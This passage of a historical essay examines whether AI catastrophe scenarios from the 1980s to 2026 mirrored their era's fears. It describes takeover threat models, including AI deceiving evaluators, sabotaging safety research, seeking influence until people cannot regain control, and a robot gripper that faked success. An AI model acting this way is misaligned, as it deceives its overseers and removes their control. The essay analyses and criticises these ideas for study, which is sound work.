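They called such a response "essential to the national defense". The catastrophe here is national decline, which could happen even if every machine works as intended. The third step is the weakest, because a country may need a computer industry but have no prospect of using it to dominate the world.

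Money followed on both sides of the Atlantic. Thirteen American companies formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), and the Pentagon launched the Strategic Computing Initiative. Britain set up the Alvey programme and the European Community set up ESPRIT. Trappl (1986), in *Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, gives budgets that sometimes differ from Garvey's:

| Programme | Trappl | Garvey |
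|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | $45 million for three years | $500 million over ten years |
| MCC (US companies) | $15 million a year for its AI project | No figure |
| Strategic Computing (US) | $600 million requested | $1 billion over ten years |
| Alvey (UK) | $300 million | $500 million |
| ESPRIT (European Community) | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion over five years |

AI was only part of some of these programmes, but on either set of figures the responses cost several times as much as the project that provoked them. Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book did not prompt all of them. MCC's founders had begun to organise in 1982, before it was published, in response to the Japanese announcement.

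The project was much less threatening than the book suggested. Garvey describes it as the first of Japan's post-war national computing projects to centre on basic research, with no plan for commercial products. Its designers wanted new hardware and AI software, and a major aim was to make computers easier to use in Japanese. Trappl explains that they also hoped to split a computation among many processors working at once, and chose the programming language Prolog partly because it suited that approach. Rosenberg adds that Japan had invited other countries to take part, but they preferred to start their own programmes.

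This episode is the clearest test of the incentives explanation, because Feigenbaum described the same project as an opportunity for collaboration in Tokyo and as a threat in the United States. He also had something to gain. He had helped to found companies that sold expert systems, and he later recalled that the people whose support he needed were "quite interested, at the time, in the surge of Japan".

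A more charitable reading is that Feigenbaum sincerely expected the project to succeed. Someone who believed that could admire it in Tokyo but fear it at home, and might well pay for his own travel to spread the warning. The book's enthusiasm for expert systems also had some basis. Muehlhauser notes that by 1986 one such program, which configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation, was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The strongest evidence against the charitable reading is that Feigenbaum had advised on the plans and was in a position to know how little they resembled a bid for economic domination. Sincere alarm about Japanese competition may explain why he gave the warning, but incentives better explain the form it took.

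Fear of Japanese cars and electronics was already widespread, so the public was receptive to a warning about Japanese computers. Weizenbaum was not impressed, and pointed out in a 1983 review that American researchers had said in 1958 that they were close to achieving nearly everything the Japanese now hoped for.

The threat from Japanese AI disappeared along with the worry about Japan's economic strength. Expert systems disappointed their buyers in the late 1980s, and Japan's economy slumped in the early 1990s. American computer scientists declared the Fifth Generation a failure but, according to Garvey, did not judge their own programmes by the same standard. One person at a Strategic Computing conference considered that programme already a success because "We've got the money."

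Critics who say that AI scenarios reflect the worries of their decade have a strong case here, because this scenario depended almost entirely on the fear of Japan. But it was about industrial competition, so its failure is almost no evidence about whether machines might escape human control.

### Missile defence and false alarms

The Strategic Computing Initiative also brought AI closer to weapons. According to Trappl, the Pentagon wanted self-driving vehicles, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system for naval battles that would forecast events, suggest actions and respond as the fighting changed. Trappl objected that an enemy who knew the rules of an expert system and had faster computers could predict its decisions. Trappl also argued that nobody could remove every error from such complicated programs, or correct an obvious mistake in the middle of a battle.

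A separate programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), made the second objection much more pressing. It grew out of President Ronald Reagan's proposal in March 1983 for a shield against nuclear missiles. The shield's computers would have to detect a launch, track thousands of warheads and decoys, assign weapons to them and check the results within about half an hour. Estimates of the software's size ran as high as ten million lines of code.

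Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), an organisation that opposed military dependence on unreliable computers, argued that nobody could make a missile defence system trustworthy. The software engineer David Parnas made the most detailed case in 1985, when he resigned from a panel that advised the Pentagon on SDI. He argued that programmers find most errors by using a program under real conditions, and the first real use of this one would be a nuclear war. They would have to guess what an enemy would do, because the enemy would choose its tactics to defeat the system. The war would be over before anyone could repair a fault. Parnas did not think AI would help, because programs built from rules of thumb are even harder to verify.

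Supporters of SDI replied that a system could be useful without being free of errors. The telephone network also ran on enormous programs, and it worked. An advisory group that reported to the Pentagon at the end of 1985 thought the software feasible if designers divided the system into loosely connected parts, so that one fault would not bring down the whole. This is a good answer to the demand for perfection, but it does not solve the problem of testing. In January 1990 a single programming error spread from switch to switch through AT&T's long-distance network and blocked millions of calls. Engineers took about nine hours to restore service, far longer than a missile attack would have allowed.

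A related argument concerned the decision to launch nuclear weapons. If a country plans to fire its missiles before incoming ones can destroy them, its leaders have only minutes to judge whether a warning is real. This makes it tempting to rely on a machine, and Rosenberg listed evaluating a possible nuclear attack among the military uses of AI that needed study.

Brian Cantwell Smith, a founder of CPSR, addressed the problem in a paper for a 1985 symposium on unintentional nuclear war. In October 1960, the American early-warning station in Greenland had reported a large Soviet missile attack because its radar had picked up the rising moon. Smith explained that proving a program correct shows only that it matches its designers' model of the world. If they left the moon out of the model, a program proved correct can still mistake it for an attack. The same year, at the main international AI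 conference, Henry Thompson of Edinburgh University argued against giving automatic systems power over such decisions, because they lacked the moral sensibility that the responsibility required.

In both Smith's moonrise example and Wiener's bottle factory, the machine follows its instructions, and the harm comes from something its designers left out. Parnas makes a different argument, that ordinary programming errors would be enough to make SDI fail.

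There are good reasons to treat these arguments as engineering judgement. In November 1979 a training exercise appeared on live American warning screens as a Soviet attack, and in June 1980 a faulty chip worth less than a dollar caused further false alarms. That October, before SDI existed, the computer scientist Charles Hoare used his Turing Award lecture to warn against Ada, a programming language developed for the Pentagon. Trappl reports that Hoare asked his audience not to allow Ada, in its current state, to be used where reliability was critical. His list of such uses began with nuclear power stations and also included missile defence and early warning. Parnas had never objected to military research in general, so his doubts probably did not come from opposition to the Pentagon.

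An incident then unknown to the public supports the same conclusion. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported American missile launches, apparently because sunlight on clouds resembled rocket flames. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. The incident became known in the West only in the 1990s, so it cannot have influenced the critics of the 1980s, but it was the kind of error they had warned about.

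The renewed Cold War probably did affect how many people listened to the argument. Trappl reports that about 400 computer scientists had joined CPSR by the mid-1980s, and describes colleagues who wondered whether their position was uncomfortably close to Robert Oppenheimer's when he was building the atomic bomb. This fits the selection explanation, in which fear of war draws attention to an argument that rests on other grounds. No one tested the prediction about SDI, because the United States ended the programme in 1993 without building the shield.

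### Moravec and Vinge

As the Cold War ended, two writers revived the idea that machines would surpass humanity. Moravec, by then a leading roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, published *Mind Children* in 1988. He estimated that the human brain performs the equivalent of about ten trillion calculations per second, by comparing the retina with computer programs that did similar work and scaling up the result. He then extended the decline in computing costs since 1900 and estimated that a supercomputer would reach this speed by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. He predicted that intelligent robots would then outcompete biological humans and inherit the Earth. Moravec welcomed this because he regarded the robots as humanity's children and hoped that people could transfer their minds into machines.

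Moravec's estimate of computer speed was, if anything, too cautious, because supercomputers passed ten trillion calculations per second in the early 2000s. No human-level machine appeared then, so fast hardware was not enough, and he had much less to say about where the software would come from.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, told a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993 that he expected people to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought the intelligence might come from a single computer, a large network, a close link between people and computers, or improvements to human biology. Like Good, he thought such an intelligence would quickly design better ones. He called the resulting break in history the "Singularity", and counted human extinction among its possible outcomes.

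The end of the Cold War cannot have produced either scenario, because Moravec had published a similar argument in a science-fiction magazine in 1979, and Vinge had described the Singularity in *Omni* in January 1983, two months before Reagan proposed SDI. In the *Omni* article, nuclear war might prevent the Singularity. Vinge remarked that an author who wanted to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to hold technology back. Solomonoff also forecast, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), that machines able to improve themselves would arrive between 1991 and 2045.

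Other AI researchers drew up lists of worries in the same years, which makes it easier to avoid picking worries in hindsight to match the scenarios. Trappl's list of the eight most important effects of AI included changes in work, a wider or narrower gap between rich and poor countries, more vulnerable weapons and more computer surveillance. Rosenberg chose work, privacy, decision-making and social organisation. Neither list includes a machine takeover, though Trappl asked how people would see themselves when faced with a superior intelligence.

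Of the period's worries, job loss is the closest match to its AI scenarios. Trappl cites a forecast by the economists Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin that rapid adoption of new technology could eliminate 20 million American jobs by 2000. Moravec's robots, which replace people in everything and not only at work, could be an extreme version of that worry. But Butler had made much the same prediction in 1863, so the fear of obsolescence was not specific to the 1980s. The falling cost of computing better explains why Moravec and Vinge felt able to put dates on human obsolescence.

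Incentives may also have influenced Moravec and Vinge. Moravec was selling a book, and Vinge's novels depended on striking ideas about the future. Unlike Feigenbaum, though, neither used his scenario to call for a national programme, and Moravec's cheerful tone would have been an odd choice for someone trying to profit from fear.

Economic rivalry appears in one step of Vinge's argument. He claimed that the economic and military advantages of automation were so great that a country which banned it would only ensure that someone else got it first. That would have sounded familiar to Americans who had spent a decade worrying about competition from Japan. It fitted the news of early 1993 less well, since the United States and Russia had signed a treaty in January to make deep cuts in their nuclear arsenals.

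## Nanotechnology, terrorism and large technology firms, 2000 to 2021

In April 2000 *Wired* magazine published *Why the future doesn't need us*, a long warning by Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) argued that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building materials and machines atom by atom) shared a danger that nuclear weapons lacked. "A bomb is blown up only once", he wrote, but an engineered microbe or a tiny machine that copies itself can spread out of control. Building a nuclear bomb also took rare materials and large facilities, while the new technologies might require only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups or even one person.

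Joy wrote about "terrorist uses" of nanotechnology 17 months before the attacks of September 2001, though anyone who read this after the attacks could have taken it for a response to them. He was influenced by an earlier terrorist, Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. Kaczynski had killed three people with bombs over 17 years and badly injured a friend of Joy's, and Joy thought he could easily have been the next target. He also remembered a Frank Herbert novel in which a bereaved molecular biologist releases a plague, and remarked that it was lucky Kaczynski had been a mathematician. Joy's fear of lone attackers was therefore partly personal, but Kaczynski's long campaign was also evidence that they are hard to stop.

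Joy took most of his ideas about AI from other people. In 1998 the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book that quoted Kaczynski at length. Kaczynski argued that people would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, until society depended on them so heavily that switching them off would be suicide. Forster had imagined much the same dependence in 1909. Joy also quoted Moravec's latest book, which makes Butler's prediction with a free market in place of natural selection. In it, robot industries compete for matter, energy and space until people can no longer afford to live.

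The fear of nanotechnology was newer and came from *Engines of Creation* (1986), in which the engineer Eric Drexler described self-copying molecular machines that could reduce all life on Earth to dust. Joy had read the book in the 1980s without much alarm, and physicists later persuaded him that such machines might never work. But in the summer of 1999 a physicist told him that molecule-sized electronic components were now practical, so he reread Drexler and took the dangers seriously. By his own account, technical news changed his mind, as the evidence explanation predicts. But he read too much into the news. He thought the breakthrough to Drexler's machines "quite likely within the next 20 years", and nobody had built one by 2020.

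Brown and Duguid, replying to Joy, recalled the 1950s, when enthusiasts predicted a nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists predicted nuclear apocalypse. The comparison suits Joy's essay, which spends several pages on the making of the atomic bomb, mainly as a lesson about scientists who kept working after their original reason had gone, and as a guide to remedies. He wanted countries to give up dangerous research and verify that others had done the same, as they had tried to do with biological weapons. The history of weapons control shaped his proposals more than his account of the danger, which rested on self-replication.

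### Nanotechnology as a tool

Joy treated nanotechnology and intelligent robots as separate dangers. Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the institute that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, combined them in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008). He imagined an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person and seeks a way to act on the physical world at its own speed. It orders custom-made biological materials from commercial suppliers and uses them to develop nanotechnology, perhaps within a week. It can then rearrange all the matter within reach to suit its goal. "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", he wrote, but it has other uses for the atoms in human bodies.

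Nanotechnology is a replaceable detail in Yudkowsky's scenario. The AI needs "rapid infrastructure", meaning any quick way to change the physical world on a large scale, and if one route fails it tries another. Any substitute must be fast, because an AI that relied on human workers and ordinary factories would move at human speed, which would give people time to notice and resist. The enthusiasm for nanotechnology around 2000 may therefore have made a sudden AI victory seem more plausible.

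Terrorism had much less influence on the chapter. Yudkowsky (2006) dated a draft of it August 2006, when terrorism dominated American security policy. Yet he reasoned that few people would destroy the world on purpose, and worried instead about researchers who wrongly believed that their AI would be friendly. He did share Joy's concern that a single actor might cause a global disaster. A safety rule that most researchers follow does little good if one careless team can build a machine that nobody can stop.

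Much of the chapter's argument was older. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, credits Good's 1965 paper with the idea of an intelligence explosion. In June 2001, three months before the attacks, Yudkowsky had asked in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* whether a superhuman mind would be "helpful or hostile". The 2006 draft also warned that researchers might assemble an AI from one working algorithm after another without understanding how the whole worked, a warning that later applied to neural networks.

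### Paperclips and *Superintelligence*

The best-known scenario from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, published in 2003, has almost no period detail. *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (Garfinkel, 2018) retells it as the story of a factory owner who receives a superintelligent machine and gives it the goal of maximising paperclip production. The machine takes over the world's resources to make paperclips, and it is so capable that nobody can stop it.

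This example combines Wiener's bottle factory with a machine as capable as Good's, so the mistake ruins the planet instead of the business. It does not depend on terrorism or nanotechnology, and a writer in 1965 could have put it together from published work.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the most developed version of the argument. Ben Garfinkel worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had founded, and he found a similar story in the book and in Yudkowsky's essays:

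1. A single AI system quickly becomes far more capable than any person or any other system.
2. Its designers give it a simple goal.
3. It pursues that goal in a way that violates what they intended, and they cannot stop it.

By 2014 machine learning, in which a system learns from data or feedback instead of following hand-written rules, was already transforming AI research. In an interview with Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel complained that Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, hardly discussed it. He recalled that the chapter on giving AI systems goals had about two paragraphs on reinforcement learning, which trains a system with rewards. Garfinkel thought the book had too little to do with the AI of its time, whereas critics usually accuse AI catastrophe scenarios of being too close to the concerns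 of their time.

### Garfinkel's objections

*Superintelligence* had first drawn Garfinkel into the field, and he had found its argument convincing. When he re-examined it, he doubted that AI would jump from minor uses to a humanlike "brain in a box" within a day or a month. AI might instead take over tasks one at a time, or many specialised systems might do the work, as Drexler had argued in a paper on AI. In either case, people would probably see small failures before catastrophic ones. One robotic gripper had already learned to look as if it was holding an object when it was not, and people had noticed.

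Howie Lempel, who conducted the interview, suggested that AI systems might not start to lie until they were good enough to get away with it. Garfinkel replied that with millions of systems in use, some would lie before they were good at it and get caught, as children do. This is a good reason to expect warnings, but companies might not act on them.

Garfinkel also objected that the classic story has designers build a capable machine first and give it a goal afterwards. In machine learning, the feedback that makes a system more capable usually shapes its behaviour at the same time. Machines had learned to recognise faces and fly helicopters, although nobody can write down exact rules for either, so they might learn human preferences in the same way. But a machine could learn what people want without being motivated to provide it. The objection therefore weakens the paperclip story more than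 the general worry about goals.

The classic case also relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that almost any goal gives a very capable AI a reason to seize resources and resist interference. Its proponents infer that a real AI would probably behave that way. Garfinkel answered that most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open, but nobody expects engineers to build one like that. The outcome depends on how the design process chooses among the possibilities. For AI, it therefore depends on whether training favours safe goals strongly enough, which Garfinkel did not claim to know.

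After developing these doubts, Garfinkel thought an existential catastrophe from an AI accident was roughly ten times less likely than before. He compared the classic arguments to a mathematical proof with missing steps, whose conclusion might still be true. He still supported more work on AI safety.

### What is easy to measure

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, had already described a catastrophe that did not rely on a sudden jump in AI capabilities. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he rejected the stereotype of a malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers humanity. He argued that machine learning would make institutions much better at pursuing whatever they could measure. People would at first correct the measures when they went wrong, but eventually the system would become too complex for them to correct through their own reasoning.

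| Institution | What it can measure | What it ends up doing |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Profit | Manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft |
| Police | Complaints and people's reported sense of security | Hiding failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens |
| Legislatures | Whether they seem to be solving problems | Undermining people's ability to see the problems |

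Christiano added a more violent possibility, in which training produces some systems that seek influence for themselves. These would score well because good behaviour is an effective way to gain influence. They would stop cooperating once a war, a cyberattack or some other shock made it impossible for people to regain control.

Christiano's post appeared in 2019, when Facebook and YouTube were under heavy criticism for using algorithms that maximised clicks and viewing time. Its opening example of a measurable task was persuading a man called Bob to vote for Alice. The post does not name any social media company, and although a critic could easily conclude that Christiano had projected social media onto the future, some of the resemblance came from readers. By July, other writers had linked to it from posts about recommendation algorithms and manipulative newsfeeds. One commenter asked whether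 it was a forecast or just a description of current events. A *Vox* article took "influence" to mean influence over people's opinions, and Christiano had to explain that control of the military was a central example of what he meant.

The ideas were also older than the social media platforms. Christiano wrote that "None of the concerns in this post are novel", and Wiener had already described a war machine that sacrificed a country for points. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once officials use them for control. The argument about influence-seeking systems relies on natural selection, which Butler had applied to machines in 1863. Social media companies did provide a new and very large example of software that pursued a measurable goal at its users' expense, so the resemblance to the worries of 2019 partly reflects evidence as well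 as the mood of the time.

### Fashion or evidence

In his 2018 talk, Garfinkel described what may have been happening as "justification drift", in which a community's interest in a subject stays constant while its reasons change. He considered this a possible sign of motivated reasoning. His audience was effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. He thought they were at risk because AI was fun to talk about, interest in AI had become part of the movement's culture, and sceptical experts rarely wrote detailed criticism.

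Evidence seems to have driven much of the change. People already doubted sudden self-improvement in late 2008, when Hanson and Yudkowsky debated it online, several years before the boom in machine learning. The boom gave researchers actual systems to reason about, which Yudkowsky had lacked in 2006. In 2016 Dario Amodei and other AI researchers described safety problems in terms their colleagues recognised from their own work.

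Christiano also kept most of the old threat model. He thought that if AI advanced very suddenly, the basic problems would be much the same but would arise inside an AI lab instead of across the world. His version still relied on the gap between the measured goal and the intended one, but it no longer required rapid progress or a single machine. Garfinkel became much less worried about accidents, and someone looking only for a new justification would have had little reason to change his mind in that way.

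Fashion may still explain why the newer arguments won support so quickly. Evidence can explain why researchers changed their arguments, but it poorly explains large commitments to arguments that few people had examined. Garfinkel said that many of the newer arguments came down to a couple of recent blog posts, and that he would not want millions of dollars and many people's careers to depend on those alone. The economist Robin Hanson objected that Christiano had merely restated the principal–agent problem, in which people hire someone, such as a mechanic, whose interests differ from theirs and whose work they cannot fully check. Hanson argued that nothing in the economic research suggested that a smarter mechanic makes the problem worse. Christiano replied, and the discussion petered out.

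The turn away from the idea of an intelligence explosion did not last. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a later paper from the research organisation Forethought, puts the idea at its centre and also lists nanotechnology among the dangers, next to bioweapons and drone swarms.

### Chiang and Alexander

In December 2017 BuzzFeed News asked a group of writers to consider the forces that had shaped the year. Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, chose capitalism and the fear of superintelligent AI. He started from an example by Elon Musk, in which an AI whose task is to pick strawberries covers the whole surface of the Earth with strawberry fields. His argument runs roughly as follows:

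1. "Superintelligence" is so poorly defined that it could just as well be a benevolent genie, or a mathematician that does nothing but prove theorems.
2. Technologists nevertheless imagine a machine that grows without limit and destroys whatever is in its way.
3. Their own companies behave like this, and capitalism rewards them for it.
4. Their fear therefore reflects their own attitudes and not a real threat.

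For the third step, Chiang cited Facebook's former motto, "Move fast and break things", and Uber's practice of persuading people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducting the payments from their earnings. He considered whether technology companies were stoking fear of AI to distract the public from their own conduct, but rejected this because Mark Zuckerberg, who would have had good reason to do so, was relaxed about AI. He attributed the fear to projection instead.

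The first step of Chiang's argument is its weak point, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky had offered a reason to prefer one picture of superintelligence over another, instrumental convergence, and Chiang did not discuss it. Without such a reason, the technologists' experience of business would be a good explanation for their choice. Instrumental convergence applies even to Chiang's harmless mathematician, which might use the atoms in people's bodies for more computing power, as one reader of the blog Slate Star Codex pointed out. Garfinkel's aeroplane example shows that this reasoning is not conclusive, but a critic has to answer it before treating the choice as arbitrary.

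Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote Slate Star Codex, replied to Chiang there in January 2018 with *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He argued that anyone who looks for resemblances will find them. For example, famous physicists draw in money that might have gone to other departments, so a critic could say that they invented black holes in their own image. Alexander was also wary of diagnosing projection in people he did not know. He described a woman who worries that her husband hates their children. Amateur therapists tell her that she must hate the children herself, and are then shocked to learn that the husband is abusing them.

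Alexander agreed that companies resemble the AI in these stories, because both pursue a narrow goal and ignore other human values. But this similarity in how they work is no evidence that such an AI cannot exist, just as the similarity between fusion power plants and stars is no evidence that fusion power plants are impossible.

He added that the theory did not start in Silicon Valley but came from Bostrom at Oxford and Yudkowsky, who he thought was then living in Chicago. He said technology billionaires took it up later. The evidence mostly supports him. Wiener and Good had no connection with Silicon Valley, and the paperclip example is a year older than Facebook and six years older than Uber. But Joy had co-founded one of Silicon Valley's best-known companies when he wrote his warning in 2000, and Yudkowsky's 2006 draft gives his institute's address as Palo Alto.

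The dates are less of a problem for the broader claim that the fear reflects capitalism in general. Wiener and Bostrom both put their machines in factories whose owners want maximum output. But Wiener also cited a genie tale for the same point, and that tale is much older than modern industry. Joy had openly blamed the competitive pressures of "global capitalism" for driving dangerous technologies forward, so the connection was not always the unconscious one that Chiang supposed.

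Several of Alexander's readers thought he had missed Chiang's point, which was to use the billionaires' fear of AI to show what is wrong with capitalism. Much the same interpretation of the essay had appeared in an AlterNet article republished by Salon (2017). Chiang did say he was far more concerned about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon, and he wanted companies to rethink how they practised capitalism, though not to abandon it. Most of Alexander's objections do not weaken this argument, because companies can do harm by pursuing profit too single-mindedly whether or not AI is dangerous.

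The rejoinder is only partly right, because Chiang also wrote that the fears did not reflect a real threat. Alexander was therefore entitled to answer that claim, and his answer succeeds. Without a reply to the technical case, Chiang commits a genetic fallacy when he concludes from the fear's source that it is false. He returned to the subject in a 2021 *New Yorker* essay, whose subtitle, as listed in Locus' *Blinks* (2021), included the prediction that the singularity "will probably never come".

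Chiang may still have been right about why Musk's strawberry story appealed to people who had built fast-growing companies. That would be a case of selection, since the same story already existed with paperclips. Chiang's criticism of companies holds up better, and it is compatible with worrying about AI. Fifteen months after Chiang's essay, Christiano described AI-driven companies that manipulate their customers for profit as one way people could lose control of the future.

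## Pandemics, rivalry with China and deployed AI agents, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Four months later the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the one-sentence warning about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) describe how such warnings spread from specialist circles into politics. They also reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, and found that few considered politics, collective action or the power of large technology companies. Their search ended in September 2024, and several scenarios published since then give politics a central role.

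Three worries of these years are obvious possible sources of the new scenarios: COVID-19, rivalry between the United States and China, and the weakening of democracy. The tests are again whether each idea came before the related worry and whether it outlasts that worry. The second test is hard to apply so soon, because most of the scenarios date from 2025 and only COVID-19 has clearly receded.

### The race in AI 2027

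Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, describe month by month how an American company they call OpenBrain builds a superintelligence of the kind Good had imagined. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI. Scott Alexander, who had answered Chiang in 2018, rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The authors ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments and companies, and collected comments from more than 100 readers. In the ending they thought more likely, things go wrong as follows:

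1. Training rewards the AI for completing difficult tasks and for seeming honest, because in most areas nobody can check whether it really is honest.
2. The AI learns goals that earn high scores but differ from the ones its makers wrote down.
3. The company uses each AI to build and check the next, until its human researchers can barely follow the work.
4. In autumn 2027 there are signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it, partly because a Chinese rival is only two months behind.
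5. The AI designs a successor that serves its own interests. By 2030 AI controls most of industry and government, and it kills almost everyone with a biological weapon.

The first two steps are a modern version of Wiener's bottle factory, with a training process in place of the owner's instruction. China matters mainly in the fourth step, where the race is the reason nobody stops the machine. In a second ending, the committee votes to slow down and people barely keep control. Lifland said in episode 50 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2026) that the authors had tried to write a safer ending, with more than two or three months to solve the technical problem, but could not find geopolitical assumptions for it that seemed realistic.

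Another country could replace China in this story, but an American company could not do so as easily. OpenBrain's domestic competitors are three to nine months behind, and the US government could order all of them to stop. The fourth step depends on there being no authority that can command both rivals. Vinge made the same argument in 1993 without naming a country, and in 1983 Feigenbaum and McCorduck named Japan as the rival. The argument is therefore older than the worry about China, and American writers have tended to choose whichever competitor worried their country most.

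The evidence for a Chinese challenge is better than the evidence for a Japanese one was. Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, checked the scenario's predictions in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). On one index of AI ability, the best Chinese models were about four months behind the American ones, where the scenario had predicted about six. The scenario's estimate that China would have 12 per cent of the world's computing power for AI still looked reasonable. But in its chapter "China Wakes Up", the Chinese leadership begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026 and sends more than 80 per cent of new chips to a single site. As far as the project could tell in August 2026, nothing like that had happened.

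Some political forecasts do come true. In a shorter scenario from August 2021, Kokotajlo predicted the sweeping controls on AI chip exports that the United States introduced in October 2022.

The authors were never very confident in the finer details of *AI 2027*. Lifland recalled giving the AI's particular goals a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. He thought it less than 50 per cent likely that an AI with the wrong goals would kill every human, since keeping people alive would take very few of its resources. In his view, humanity has already lost once everyone defers to such an AI, and the biological weapon, the part of the scenario that most resembles a pandemic, is just one way the story could end.

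Lifland also pointed out that careful forecasting can produce a future that looks too much like the present, and suspected that *AI 2027* contained too few surprises for this reason. Suppose some extraordinary event has a 3 per cent chance of happening in any month. A writer who always chooses the most likely outcome will leave it out every time, yet the chance of at least one such event over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52 per cent.

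### Losing influence bit by bit

Other scenarios don't involve a sudden takeover. Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive catastrophes, in which an AI abruptly seizes control, from accumulative ones, in which many smaller harms weaken society until it can no longer recover from a shock. Jedlička lists the harms in Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm" scenario: manipulation, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights.

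A reader could have compiled much of that list from the newspapers of 2024, but surveillance and changes in work were already on Trappl's list in 1986. Kasirzadeh's failure mechanism would also work with different harms, because it requires only that they add up faster than societies can repair the damage.

Kulveit and colleagues explain in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) why institutions might stop serving people even if nobody intended it. Governments and companies look after people partly because they need their labour, taxes, spending and military service. As AI replaces these contributions, institutions have less reason to do so. The economy needs fewer workers, AI-generated material increasingly shapes culture, and the state can function without much public participation. Each change makes the others harder to resist.

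The scenario clearly resembles worries about democracy, but Forster had imagined a similar loss of control through dependence on machines in 1909, and Kaczynski described one in the 1990s. Kulveit and colleagues added the claim that institutions treat people well because they need them. That claim rests on the history of states and markets, and it would remain a reason for concern even if confidence in democracy recovered.

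Jedlička's critique of both papers, published in August 2026, focuses on how people would respond. He argues that the papers describe feedback that makes each harm worse but leave out feedback that might slow or reverse it. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, screenwriters went on strike partly over AI, and anti-AI protesters went on hunger strike. Jedlička expects opposition to grow because AI threatens highly skilled workers who are good at organising. He also doubts that people would lose influence in the same way everywhere, because Europe, China and the United States have such different laws and institutions.

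Jedlička is right that a scenario should explain why resistance fails, but his examples do not show that resistance would succeed. He concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. The screenwriters had leverage because the studios still needed them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that need. Jedlička also reports that they expect security forces equipped with AI to hold off a revolution, so they give at least one reason for the public's weakness, though he thinks they hardly develop it. His criticism works better against Kasirzadeh, whose scenario he faults for ignoring conflict altogether.

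Jedlička proposes the term "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of superhuman AI alone changes society enough to redirect the technology. A prediction of catastrophe could then prove false because it provoked a ban. This makes these scenarios harder to judge later, because the absence of a catastrophe might mean either that the danger was imaginary or that the warning worked.

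### Seizing power with AI

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of Forethought consider an AI that does exactly what its controllers want. Anyone seizing a country by force has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. A coup in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. AI systems able to do the work of soldiers and officials would remove that need.

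The paper describes three ways it could happen. A head of state or a company's leaders could openly replace people with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone could secretly build loyalty to themselves into systems that a government later adopts for its army. Or a small group could keep the most powerful AI to itself and use it to plan, persuade and hack on a scale nobody else could match.

The paper appeared in April 2025, when many political scientists were warning about the decline of democracy in the United States and elsewhere. Those warnings may well have won it readers. But Wiener had warned in *The Human Use of Human Beings* in 1950, when the obvious political worry was totalitarianism, that the real danger of governing machines was that a person or small group would use them to control everybody else. The idea has appeared alongside two quite different worries, so neither is enough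 to explain it.

The third step does depend on recent conditions, because a small group can keep the best AI to itself only if very few organisations can build it. In 2025 very few could, mainly because of the cost of chips and data centres. If cheap models caught up, exclusive access would matter less, although secret loyalties would still be possible.

### Engineered pandemics

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, by then the chief executive of Anthropic, told a US Senate committee that within two to three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. Experts already had the necessary knowledge, and he worried that AI would supply it to people without their training. After three years of COVID-19, most people already knew that a virus could disrupt life across the world.

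The fear of an engineered plague predates COVID-19. Joy raised it in 2000, with a 1982 novel in mind. The proposed source of the knowledge needed to make one changed after 2022. Joy had imagined that this knowledge would simply become available, while Amodei expected a chatbot to explain it.

This is also the one threat model whose matching worry has faded. The World Health Organization ended the global COVID-19 emergency in May 2023, the same month as the statement on extinction. AI companies then took the scenario more seriously, whereas it should have faded too if it had been a projection of fear about the virus. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons.

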